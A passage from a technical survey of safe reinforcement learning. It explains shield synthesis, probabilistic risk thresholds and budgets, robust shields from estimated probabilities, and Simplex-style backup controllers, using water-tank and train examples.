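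The proof is the induction for invariant sets again, with the winning region as the set. For every observation, at least one action keeps the game in the region, and the shield allows only such actions. The rule's automaton can therefore reach its error state only after the abstraction has reached its own, which would mean that the environment did something the abstraction excludes. The result is a hard guarantee for an unlimited time, during training and afterwards. (If the starting state is outside the winning region, no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements in that case, if possible.)

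The guarantee of an available action is a real addition compared with JSC, where an engineer has to check this separately.

Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if there is at least one environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which that action leads to a violation with non-zero probability whatever the learner does afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues construct this environment by making every next observation that the abstraction allows equally likely. The shield blocks an action only if some finite sequence of allowed observations ends in a violation, and each such sequence has a positive probability in this environment.

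This is weaker than it may sound, because the real environment can be much more benign than the constructed one. If the tank's inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres is safe, but the shield still forbids it.

The shield forbids an action even when the risk is small. In Waga and colleagues' version, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres per second with equal probability, and 0 or 1 litre flows out with equal probability. The shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres, although this causes an overflow only if the level rises by 2 litres in each of the next three seconds, which has a probability of (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. Probabilistic shields let an engineer accept some of this risk.

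### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find an optimal policy in any ordinary MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under two conditions, this guarantee also holds for shielded learning, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP.

The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's state determines the shield's. An agent that sees only the water level would find the same action sometimes available and sometimes not at the same level, for no apparent reason. If a shield placed after the learner picks replacement actions itself, it may pick them at random, but the probabilities in each situation must stay fixed during training.

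Learning converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may get less reward than the best policy overall. The convergence result applies only to algorithms already proven to converge without a shield.

The original experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, now mostly of historical interest, used two small grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took 2 seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded and unshielded agents both learned an optimal policy for the tank, but the shielded ones learned it sooner.

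In *Seaquest*, the agent controls a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged. The agent worked from the screen image, but the shield got its inputs, such as the oxygen level and the depth, directly from the simulator, so the experiment assumed that the shield had perfect sensors.

### How shields compare with JSC

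Könighofer and colleagues describe JSC as a related idea that arose independently. The two methods differ most in their models. Fulton and Platzer use differential equations, so one proof covers every positive braking force and every instant between two decisions. A shield's abstraction is finite and contains specific numbers. If the tank's maximum inflow rises from 2 to 3 litres per second, the old shield is no longer valid, and a new one must forbid opening above 90 litres instead of 93. The abstraction also describes the system one step at a time, so it can miss a collision between two steps unless the engineer allows for it.

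The abstraction clearly covers the real behaviour of a tank measured in whole litres, but for a moving machine this needs a proof. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that a correct abstraction already exists. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build one with a standard method. It divides the continuous states into grid cells and works out, for each cell and action, every cell that the machine could reach under any disturbance within stated bounds. Every real path then has a counterpart in the abstraction. Larger cells make the shield more cautious, because it has to treat a whole cell as unsafe if any part of it is.

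A synthesized shield is easier to update when requirements change. Recomputing the tank's shield takes less than a second and needs no proof expertise, whereas a changed model in JSC may need a new invariant and proof. But a shield is only as reliable as the program that computes it, which is larger than KeYmaera X's core.

Rules about sequences are also easier to express in LTL. An engineer could write the wear rule in differential dynamic logic by adding a clock that restarts whenever the valve moves, and testing the clock before the next move. The translation from LTL adds the equivalent memory automatically. Once the memory is part of the state, both methods search for an invariant set. LTL's advantage is therefore convenience, which grows quickly as rules accumulate.

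A shield seems the better choice when safety depends on a fairly small number of discrete conditions and on the order of events. Justified speculative control is more attractive for a machine whose motion follows known equations, especially if the same proof has to cover many versions of the machine.

### What happens outside the abstraction

In the game, a state counts as safe if the rule has not been broken or if the abstraction has already failed. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states where the abstraction has failed into a single "paradise" state, from which the controller always wins.

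If such states counted as lost, the environment could win from anywhere by doing something the abstraction excludes, and no shield would ever exist.

When a running system violates the abstraction, the shield stops restricting the learner. Suppose a pressure surge lets in 3 litres per second. The valve opens at 93 litres, and one second later the tank holds 96 litres, although the abstraction allowed at most 95. The game is now in the paradise state, which is in the winning region. Every action leads back to that state, so the shield allows every action.

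The freedom could be useful here. If the valve stays open for two more seconds, as the wear rule requires, the level passes 99 litres and the tank overflows. Closing the valve immediately breaks the wear rule but prevents the overflow. The learner is now allowed to do this, but nothing ensures that it will.

The guarantee lapses here, as it does in JSC. But JSC restores its restrictions when a later transition fits the model, while the original shield stays in the paradise state until someone resets it. Like basic JSC but unlike JSCQ, the original shield also leaves the learner's objective unchanged, so the agent continues to save energy as before.

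Fulton and Platzer intended this freedom and argued for it, whereas in shielding it is a side effect of how the game has to be set up. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for a system that is outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. An engineer could use the same fallback to replace the paradise state's free choice, though without a proof that it will work.

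### Larger systems and changing rules

Solving a game takes time proportional to its size, but the game can be enormous, partly because of the rule. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This is growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at n = 5. They use a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), for which synthesis takes polynomial time.

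The other cause is the environment. Engineers keep the abstraction small by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states this way, but that real applications may need far more.

Partial observability makes a shield harder to compute, because the shield must track every state the system might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this by computing several local shields, each for a smaller set of states, and combining them.

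Some rules change as the agent acts. A robot exploring an unknown building, for instance, has to avoid each new obstacle it discovers. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that can see a small square area around itself. If the area has 20 × 20 cells, obstacles can be arranged in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways, too many to compute a shield for each in advance. Computing a new shield after every step is possible but slow.

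Before the robot starts, a program computes one shield for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle. At run time, the dynamic shield combines the shields for the obstacles in view and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. It then has to remove dead ends, because one shield may allow only a left turn in a state where another allows only a right turn, leaving no action. The robot must avoid that state and any other state from which a disturbance could force it there.

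The advance computation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Updates took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. But in the model, the robot makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would come too late on a real machine.

The robot also needs a safe way to switch from one shield to the next, since a newly visible obstacle may leave the new shield with no safe action in the robot's current state. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. If the new shield does not cover the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old one, which still has a safe path within the previously visible area. They prove that if the obstacles don't move, the robot never collides and always has an action available. In their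 simulations the robot sometimes got stuck, which is consistent with the theorem.

Waga and colleagues also call their shield "dynamic", but they update the model, not the rule. Their shield learns its model from the agent's experience and needs no prior knowledge of the system. It allows actions it has no data on, because otherwise the agent could not explore. It greatly reduced accidents during training but can't rule them out.

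Georgescu and colleagues change the rule itself when an assumption about the environment turns out to be false. In one of their examples, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements.

Their system detects the violation, pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If no controller can meet the requirements under the weaker assumption, the system weakens the requirements too. It then computes a new shield. For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

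In the tests that violated the assumption, the repaired shield satisfied the new rule in every run. A fixed shield that enforced both original requirements, and allowed the agent's action when they conflicted, did not satisfy the new rule in any run. The comparison somewhat favors the repaired shield, because the new rule permits the mine to flood while methane is present. Pausing the agent is also easier in a simulation than in a real mine, where the water keeps rising during the pause.

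Other recent shields can enforce a wider range of rules. Liveness is difficult to enforce because no single action violates it, so a shield has no definite moment to intervene. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shifts the probabilities of a trained policy towards actions that make progress on the goal, and an operator can adjust the strength of this shift while the system is running. Its shields can also adapt to new rules and failed actuators. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces tasks with deadlines throughout learning, including visits to moving targets whose paths are unknown.

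Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop shields that handle continuous states and actions without relying on a finite list of actions. The main difficulty is ensuring that every state has a safe action. Kim and colleagues prove that one can verify this even for rules that depend on history, such as a ban on going round in circles.

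A computed shield may also be hard to understand, which matters if an engineer has to judge whether the rule was the right one. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) generate decision trees that explain why the shield allows some actions and blocks others. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that lets users compute a shield and attach it to a standard training program in a few lines of code. Users of the underlying tool previously had to extract the shield's lookup table and connect it themselves. They still have to write the model of the environment, which Pranger and Könighofer regard as the main remaining obstacle. TempestPy generates the model automatically for a set of small grid worlds, but for a realistic system an engineer has to decide what the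 model may leave out.

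## What can a shield promise when outcomes are random?

A worst-case shield treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same way as a likely one. This works for the water tank, because every state in the winning region has an action that rules out a violation. On an icy road, any action, even gentle braking, might end in a skid. Then no state has an action that rules out a violation, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

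Even when a perfectly safe option exists, a worst-case shield may permit almost nothing else. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) simulated a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained only for reward had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. The worst-case shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

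A probabilistic shield allows a stated amount of risk. Its safety model is an MDP, so an engineer has to supply the probability of each transition, not just a list of possible transitions.

### Scoring actions by risk

The shield gives each action a in each state s a score:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from s′. The score therefore assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this action.

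Waga and colleagues' version of the tank illustrates the scores. In each of the three seconds that the valve has to stay open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

| Level when the valve opens | Rise that causes an overflow | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 93 litres | 7 litres (impossible) | 0 |
| 94 litres | 6 litres | 1.6% |
| 95 litres | 5 litres or more | 10.9% |
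| 96 litres | 4 litres or more | 34.4% |

An absolute threshold λ allows an action if

risk(s, a) ≤ λ.

With λ = 5%, the agent may open the valve at 94 litres but not at 95. There may be states where no action passes this test. In those states, the shields of Pranger and Könighofer allow only the actions with the lowest risk.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) argues for a relative threshold, because in some states every action is dangerous and one can only ask which is relatively safe. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as

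δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min risk(s, a′),

where the minimum is over all actions a′ available in s and δ lies between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 10% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 20%. At least one action always passes.

When the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side of this rule is zero, so the rule forbids every action with any risk, for any positive δ. At 94 litres, leaving the valve closed has no risk, so the rule forbids opening it, as the worst-case shield does. Heck and colleagues saw the same effect in all their benchmarks.

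A shield can avoid this by comparing actions' chances of staying safe instead of their risks. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the best action has a 75% chance of staying safe and the threshold is 0.6. A relative threshold then allows any action with at least a 0.6 × 75% = 45% chance of staying safe, while an absolute threshold requires 60%.

Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, computes the risks once before training and stores them, so a user can try several thresholds without repeating the calculation. They tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a grid where the agent may slip into lava. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training with only a few violations. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. The software lists every state of the model explicitly, so it only works for small state spaces.

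### How far ahead to look

If some risk is unavoidable in every minute of operation, a violation will eventually happen whatever the agent does. Every action then has a risk of 1, so a shield can't use risk to choose between them. Many probabilistic shields therefore count only violations within the next k steps.

However, a shield with a short horizon can miss danger. When the train is moving at 10 m/s with 20 m of track left, it can accelerate for one second and still be on the permitted track, so a shield with a one-second horizon detects no risk. A shield with a two-second horizon detects that the train will then overrun even if it brakes for the next second. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two adjacent decisions.

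A program can also compute the shield while the agent is running. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction, so the program can use that time to compute the risk of each option there, taking into account all the positions other agents may have reached by then. Because the program never has to analyse the whole environment, the environment can be large or change over time. But the computation time has no upper limit, so the robot must be able to wait at the junction if the result is late.

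### A limit on each step is not a limit on the run

Suppose a shield allows a 1% risk of a violation at every step, and the agent takes the full risk each time. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The tank has the same problem. An agent that always opens the valve at 94 litres takes a 1.6% risk each time, so a 5% threshold never blocks it. After 100 fillings, the chance that the tank has never overflowed is only 21%.

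One could divide the permitted risk equally among the steps. A limit of 0.01% per step keeps the total risk of a 100-step run below 1%. But a run of 10,000 steps would again have a 63% chance of a violation, and no positive limit per step is small enough for an unlimited run. An equal split is also wasteful because it reserves risk for steps where taking a risk gains nothing.

A shield can do better by keeping track of the risks already taken. One of Heck and colleagues' examples amounts to a journey in three stages, with a 20% limit on the risk of a crash over the whole journey. In each of the first two stages, the agent can choose between a safe route and a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk.

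| Shortcuts taken | Risk for the whole journey |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

A shield with an absolute threshold of 20% gives each shortcut a score of 19%, because the score covers only what can happen from the present state onward. The shield therefore allows both. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent did not take the first, and the present state doesn't record whether it did.

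The gap can be large. In a simulated power-management task with a limit of 1%, Heck and colleagues measured a violation probability of 47.9% under a per-step shield, which gave no protection because it allowed every action.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues want a shield to be both safe and permissive. A shield is *safe* if it keeps every policy's probability of a violation over the whole run at or below a limit ν, and *permissive* if it never interferes with a policy that already meets the limit. The worst-case shield is both when ν = 0. For any ν strictly between 0 and 1, however, they prove that there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield is both.

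In the counterexample with ν = 50%, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door that always leads to a crash. A policy that takes the fatal door only in the left room crashes half the time, which is within the limit, and so does a policy that takes it only in the right room. A policy that takes the fatal door in both rooms always crashes.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the fatal door. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the shield can't observe. If the shield blocks the choice, it may interfere with a safe policy. If it allows the choice, it must block the fatal door in the right room, which interferes with the other safe policy.

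The shield therefore has to make an assumption about the paths the run did not take:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it allows both fatal doors.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour. It always keeps to the limit, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as the worst-case shield.
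- A *saturated* shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, it could allow the fatal door in the left room and forbid it in the right one, or the reverse.

Saturated shields always exist, but safety alone gives no reason to choose one over another. Heck and colleagues use the agent's past behaviour to choose. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's choices. It adds each choice to the shield if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield allows would meet the limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up so much of the allowed risk that a more useful choice can't be added later.

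The program can also build the shield without a log, while the agent is operating, but it must wait until each run ends to update the shield. If it updated the shield during a run, it would allow the fatal door in whichever room the agent entered.

In the slippery corridor with a limit of 20%, this online shield allowed 93.6% of the reward-seeking agent's choices, compared with 2% for the worst-case shield. With a limit of 5%, it allowed no more than the worst-case shield did. It needed up to about 430 MB of memory, while the simpler shields never needed more than 14 MB. That seems a modest amount of memory for a guarantee about the whole run. The shield also requires exact transition probabilities, which are harder to provide. The limit applies to each run separately, so violations can still accumulate over many training runs.

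### Letting the agent divide up the risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that is safe and, under mild assumptions, admits every safe policy. This doesn't contradict the five-state example, because this shield gets more information from the agent.

The agent starts with a violation budget p, the probability of a violation that it may still incur. Whenever it chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. Two rules apply:

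- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get a budget below the smallest risk achievable from it. If the rule is already broken, that risk is 1.

The average budget can therefore never rise above p. Every run that has broken the rule has a budget of 1, so the share of such runs can't exceed p.

In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with a budget of 50% and has to divide it before the toss. It can assign 100% to either room, leaving nothing for the other, but not to both. The shield no longer depends on a guess about what the agent would have done in the other room.

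The learning problem becomes more complicated because the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic for the budgets in their experiments.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier method, handled limits between 0.1% and 5% in environments with up to 100,000 states, but it needs the exact transition probabilities, which people usually have to estimate from data. If an action causes no slip in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of the slip probability is zero, and a shield built on that estimate treats the action as perfectly safe.

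A confidence interval better reflects the uncertainty. After 100 trials without a slip, a 95% interval still includes slip probabilities of up to 3.6%. A shield depends on many such estimates, which must all be correct at once. For 95% confidence in a whole model with 1,000 transitions, the upper limit for this action rises to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes around 10,000 trials without a slip.

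Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a robust shield by putting an interval around each transition probability. These intervals define a robust MDP, a set of models that contains the true one with a stated confidence. The shield then applies its budget rule to the worst model in the set.

They assume access to samples of every action in every state, for instance from a simulator. They also require knowing either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Otherwise, no amount of data could rule out an unseen outcome.

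Their theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every policy the shield admits has at most probability p of violating the rule over the whole run. With 95% confidence and p = 1%, there is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading, in which case the 1% limit may be wrong for every run. Counting both risks, the chance of a violation in a single run is at most about 6%.

In tests on two variants each of a streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, the robust shields stayed within the limit. Shields built on simple estimates often exceeded it when there were few samples. In one Pacman variant, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield existed. Each evaluation covered 15 episodes, too few to check a small violation probability directly, so the assurance comes mostly from the theorem.

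**Shields from a fixed dataset.** Collecting more data is sometimes too dangerous or expensive. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from an existing dataset. It assumes we know which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible.

For an action with N recorded outcomes in a state, their intervals extend

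η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N)

on either side of the estimate, where δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. With 1,000 transitions and 90% confidence overall, it takes about 2,000 records of an action in a given state to get within 5 percentage points. Few datasets will have that many for every state and action.

The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every allowed action leaves at least a 1 − θ chance of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state, provided that the agent takes the safest actions from then on. The guarantee doesn't count risks already taken, so it doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. The theorem also requires every state to have an action that meets the threshold. If a state has none, the practical version uses the actions that come closest.

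Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with algorithms that improve on an existing policy and fall back on it where data are scarce. The shield also removes unsafe actions from the old policy, which makes the fallback safer. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, and the shield helped most with small datasets. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On another benchmark, a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

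*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) computes invariant sets for random systems from data, without requiring the transition probabilities. It adopts an existing probabilistic definition, under which a set is invariant if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

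One shielding method relies on the assumption that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, with only the weights unknown. Data from one state can then be used to estimate probabilities for others, which is necessary when there are infinitely many states. The shield also needs an initial safe set.

The certificate holds with confidence η, but only if the data used to check the set are separate from the data used to find it. A set chosen because it looked safe in some data will also look safe when checked against the same data.

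The team tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With the shield, all 30 runs were free of violations for each of two learning algorithms, compared with 9 out of 30 without it. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other. The experiment shows that the shield can be useful, but it hardly tests the probabilistic guarantee, because the car's motion has no randomness and the team tuned the width of the confidence bounds by hand.

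The guarantee also covers only N steps, and the team writes its online algorithm for N = 1. With ε = 1%, the certified chance of staying inside the set for 100 steps would again be about 37%.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's probabilities as the agent explores during training, and recompute the shield from those estimates. They have to decide when to recompute it and how to balance safety against exploration. This balance is hardest at the start, when there is almost no data, because a cautious shield may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would justify relaxing it, while a lenient one offers little protection.

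### When a guarantee without probabilities is stronger

The theorem behind justified speculative control (JSC) covers every outcome the model allows and uses no probabilities.

Such a proof, if it exists, gives a stronger guarantee than any of those above. It holds for any probabilities of the listed outcomes, so nobody has to estimate them, and they can change with the weather. The guarantee also doesn't weaken over time, because a risk of zero at each step adds up to zero over any number of steps.

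For some systems no such proof exists. Suppose a train's brakes fail completely on one journey in a million. If the model includes this failure, no moving train is safe, so the proof can't succeed. Leaving the failure out lets the proof succeed, but only by assuming that the brakes work. The real risk may still be one in a million per journey, and it is easier to overlook in an assumption than in the proof itself.

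A wrong model is also easier to detect when it has no probabilities. JSC's model monitor can reject a model after a single transition that the model excludes. A model that gives a 1% chance of slipping is consistent with any single slip. Three slips in ten steps would be strong evidence against it, since under that model this happens in only about one in 9,000 ten-step runs. But by then the agent has already slipped three times.

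An engineer can also combine the two approaches. Pranger and Könighofer's software can compute shields for stochastic games, in which some outcomes are random and an opponent chooses others to be as bad as possible. In one such game, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary, and they set the permitted risk to zero. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded one kept getting caught. For the train, an engineer could assume the worst reaction time and track gradient within known bounds and treat brake failure as random.

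## How does a backup controller keep exploration safe?

Most of the shields described so far require an analysis of every state the system might reach, but a backup controller requires much less. An engineer supplies one controller that reliably brings the system to safety, and the learner may do anything that leaves this controller enough time to take over. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes. The instructor must brake early enough but doesn't have to predict everything the student will do.

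### The Simplex architecture

Engineers used backup controllers long before they applied them to reinforcement learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe the Simplex architecture, which they developed so that factories and military systems could upgrade their control software without shutting down. The standard protection against failures was to run the same software on several computers and use the majority output, which makes upgrades difficult. With three computers, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it. If two computers run the new software and it has a bug, their faulty output wins the vote.

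Simplex pairs a complex controller that performs well but is unverified with a simple safety controller, and a decision module switches between them. Sha and his co-authors demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller balances it. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the running control software, and report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

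Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose someone has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast program safely by letting it rearrange the list, checking that the result is in order, and running the slow program if the check fails or the fast program takes too long. The check is easy no matter how complicated the fast program is.

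There is no simple test for whether a steering command is right, so the decision module checks whether the safety controller could still keep the system safe from the resulting state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one version of this check, which works out what would happen if the complex controller acted for a single control interval and the safety controller acted from then on.

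The safety controller only helps if it and the decision module run in every control cycle. An operating-system crash that stops either of them removes the protection, even if both programs are correct. Sha therefore requires evidence that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

Reinforcement learning researchers took up related ideas in the 2000s. Perkins and Barto (2002) let an agent switch among several controllers designed so that any sequence of switches was safe. Gillula and Tomlin (2012) used a precomputed safety analysis to protect a quadrotor while it learned to track a ground target. Such an analysis quickly requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows, and if the obstacles differ from place to place, their positions become state variables too.

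### One step of model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids the advance analysis by checking only the state that the system is about to enter. Each decision has four steps:

1. Predict the state that the learner's proposed action would lead to.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state for up to N steps.
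3. If the simulated run reaches a known invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, carry out the learner's action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's action.

For the train, the backup is full braking, and the invariant set contains every state in which the train is standing still before point e. Suppose the train is moving at 10 m/s and the learner proposes to accelerate for one second. The simulation gives:

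| Simulated moment | Speed | Track left (30 m at the start) | Track left (20 m at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After accelerating for 1 s | 12 m/s | 19 m | 9 m |
| After braking for 1 s | 7 m/s | 9.5 m | past e by 0.5 m |
| After braking for 2 s | 2 m/s | 5 m | |
| After braking for 2.4 s | 0 m/s | 4.6 m | |

With 30 m left, the simulated train stops in time, so the learner may accelerate. With 20 m left, the simulated train passes e, so the real train brakes. The threshold is again 25.4 m (11 m for the acceleration plus 14.4 m for the braking), but this time nobody had to derive a formula for it.

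The invariant set in this example is tiny and almost trivial to verify, since a train standing still with its brakes on stays where it is. The simulation extends it to a much larger set of states from which the train can reach the invariant set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how to find such sets for vehicles that can't simply stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that never comes too close to a neighbouring spacecraft.

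The backup rarely has to finish its manoeuvre. After one second of braking, the learner proposes another action, and it regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check. Some systems instead keep the backup in control until a separate release condition holds, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

### The proof and its premises

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup can safely reach the invariant set from it within the allowed number of steps. He proves by induction that the system only ever visits recoverable states:

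- The system starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable.
- If the learner's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable, because the simulation has just demonstrated the recovery.
- If the action fails the check, the backup acts. The current state is recoverable, so the next state is one step further along a successful recovery. If the system is already in the invariant set, the backup keeps it there.

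The recoverable states therefore also form an invariant set, although the method never computes the whole set. The computation needed for each check grows only linearly with N. If the computer runs out of time, it can treat the check as failed and use the backup, which is still safe.

This hard guarantee has no time limit and holds for any learner, but it requires a deterministic model that predicts the system exactly, accurate knowledge of where the obstacles are, and a start in the invariant set. The simulation must also check positions often enough. If a drone flies at 10 m/s and the simulation checks its position every 0.1 seconds, the drone moves a metre between checks, so the simulation could miss a collision with a thin wall. Hobbs and colleagues suggest smaller time steps or a safety margin that covers the movement between checks.

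An engineer therefore has to verify the invariant set, the controller that keeps the system inside it, the accuracy of the predictions, and the software that switches between controllers. The learner does not have to be verified, and neither does the part of the backup that steers the system back to the invariant set, since the simulation tests each recovery before the system relies on it. Bastani trains this part with reinforcement learning too.

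*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) likewise proves that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the checks prevent collisions.

### Why a weak backup makes the system cautious

Suppose the backup controller brakes the train at only 2 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². Stopping from 12 m/s then takes 36 m, so the train needs 47 m of track ahead, instead of 25.4 m, before it may accelerate. The system is just as safe as long as the simulation uses the weaker braking, but it rejects many actions that a stronger backup would allow.

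A short simulation can also make the check too restrictive. If the simulation ends after two seconds of braking, the train is still moving at 2 m/s and has not reached the invariant set, so the check forbids acceleration at 10 m/s even with a kilometre of clear track. By contrast, a short horizon makes a probabilistic shield too permissive.

Bastani's experiment used a cart that had to move slowly to the right while balancing a pole. Without the part of the backup controller that steers the cart back to the invariant set, the cart could never leave that set and hardly moved. With the full backup, it travelled much further. Under the learned policy alone, it travelled further still and was perfectly safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the learned policy's measured safety fell to almost zero, while the shielded cart remained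 safe.

The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because Bastani used a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations to verify the invariant set. He acknowledges this gap but argues that the approximation is accurate enough in practice.

### Choosing a better way out

A backup that always brakes can also stop the agent from finishing its task. A robot stops in front of an obstacle, tries to move on, and stops again. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues observed that the backup often intervened more frequently as training went on, because the agent learned to head straight for the goal and kept getting blocked.

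In the dynamic version, a planner takes over when the learner's action fails the check. It searches for a short sequence of actions that earns a high reward and visits only recoverable states, so the robot might steer around the obstacle instead of stopping. The planner looks five steps ahead and uses the learner's estimates of long-term reward beyond that. If it finds no plan, the ordinary backup acts. The backup still defines which states are recoverable, so the safety proof still applies.

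They tested both versions on eight tasks with moving obstacles. Averaged over the results table, the dynamic shield intervened about 21 times per episode and the original about 90 times, which matches the 76% reduction they report. They also give averages of 24.7 and 124.1 in the text, which don't fit the table. In the hardest task, where a robot that could accelerate in any direction had to pass through two rotating walls, the average reward rose from −0.9 to 13.0.

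They also prove that if a planner looking n steps ahead has unlimited time to search, the reward lost during recovery shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. With a typical γ of 0.99, looking five steps ahead reduces the bound by only 5%, so the experiments are better evidence that the planner helps. Each planning step took 0.4 seconds in unoptimised code, which is too slow for many machines. The method also needs a perfect deterministic model.

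*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to systems with finitely many states. The shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next N steps, so it can intervene before the agent reaches the edge of the safe region. It then simulates the agent and the shield together to estimate which safe action leads to the most reward. A separate check of each action guarantees safety, so a poor simulation can lower the reward without making the agent unsafe. In the paper's grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best path, even when the environment had changed since training.

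### When the agent has to learn the model

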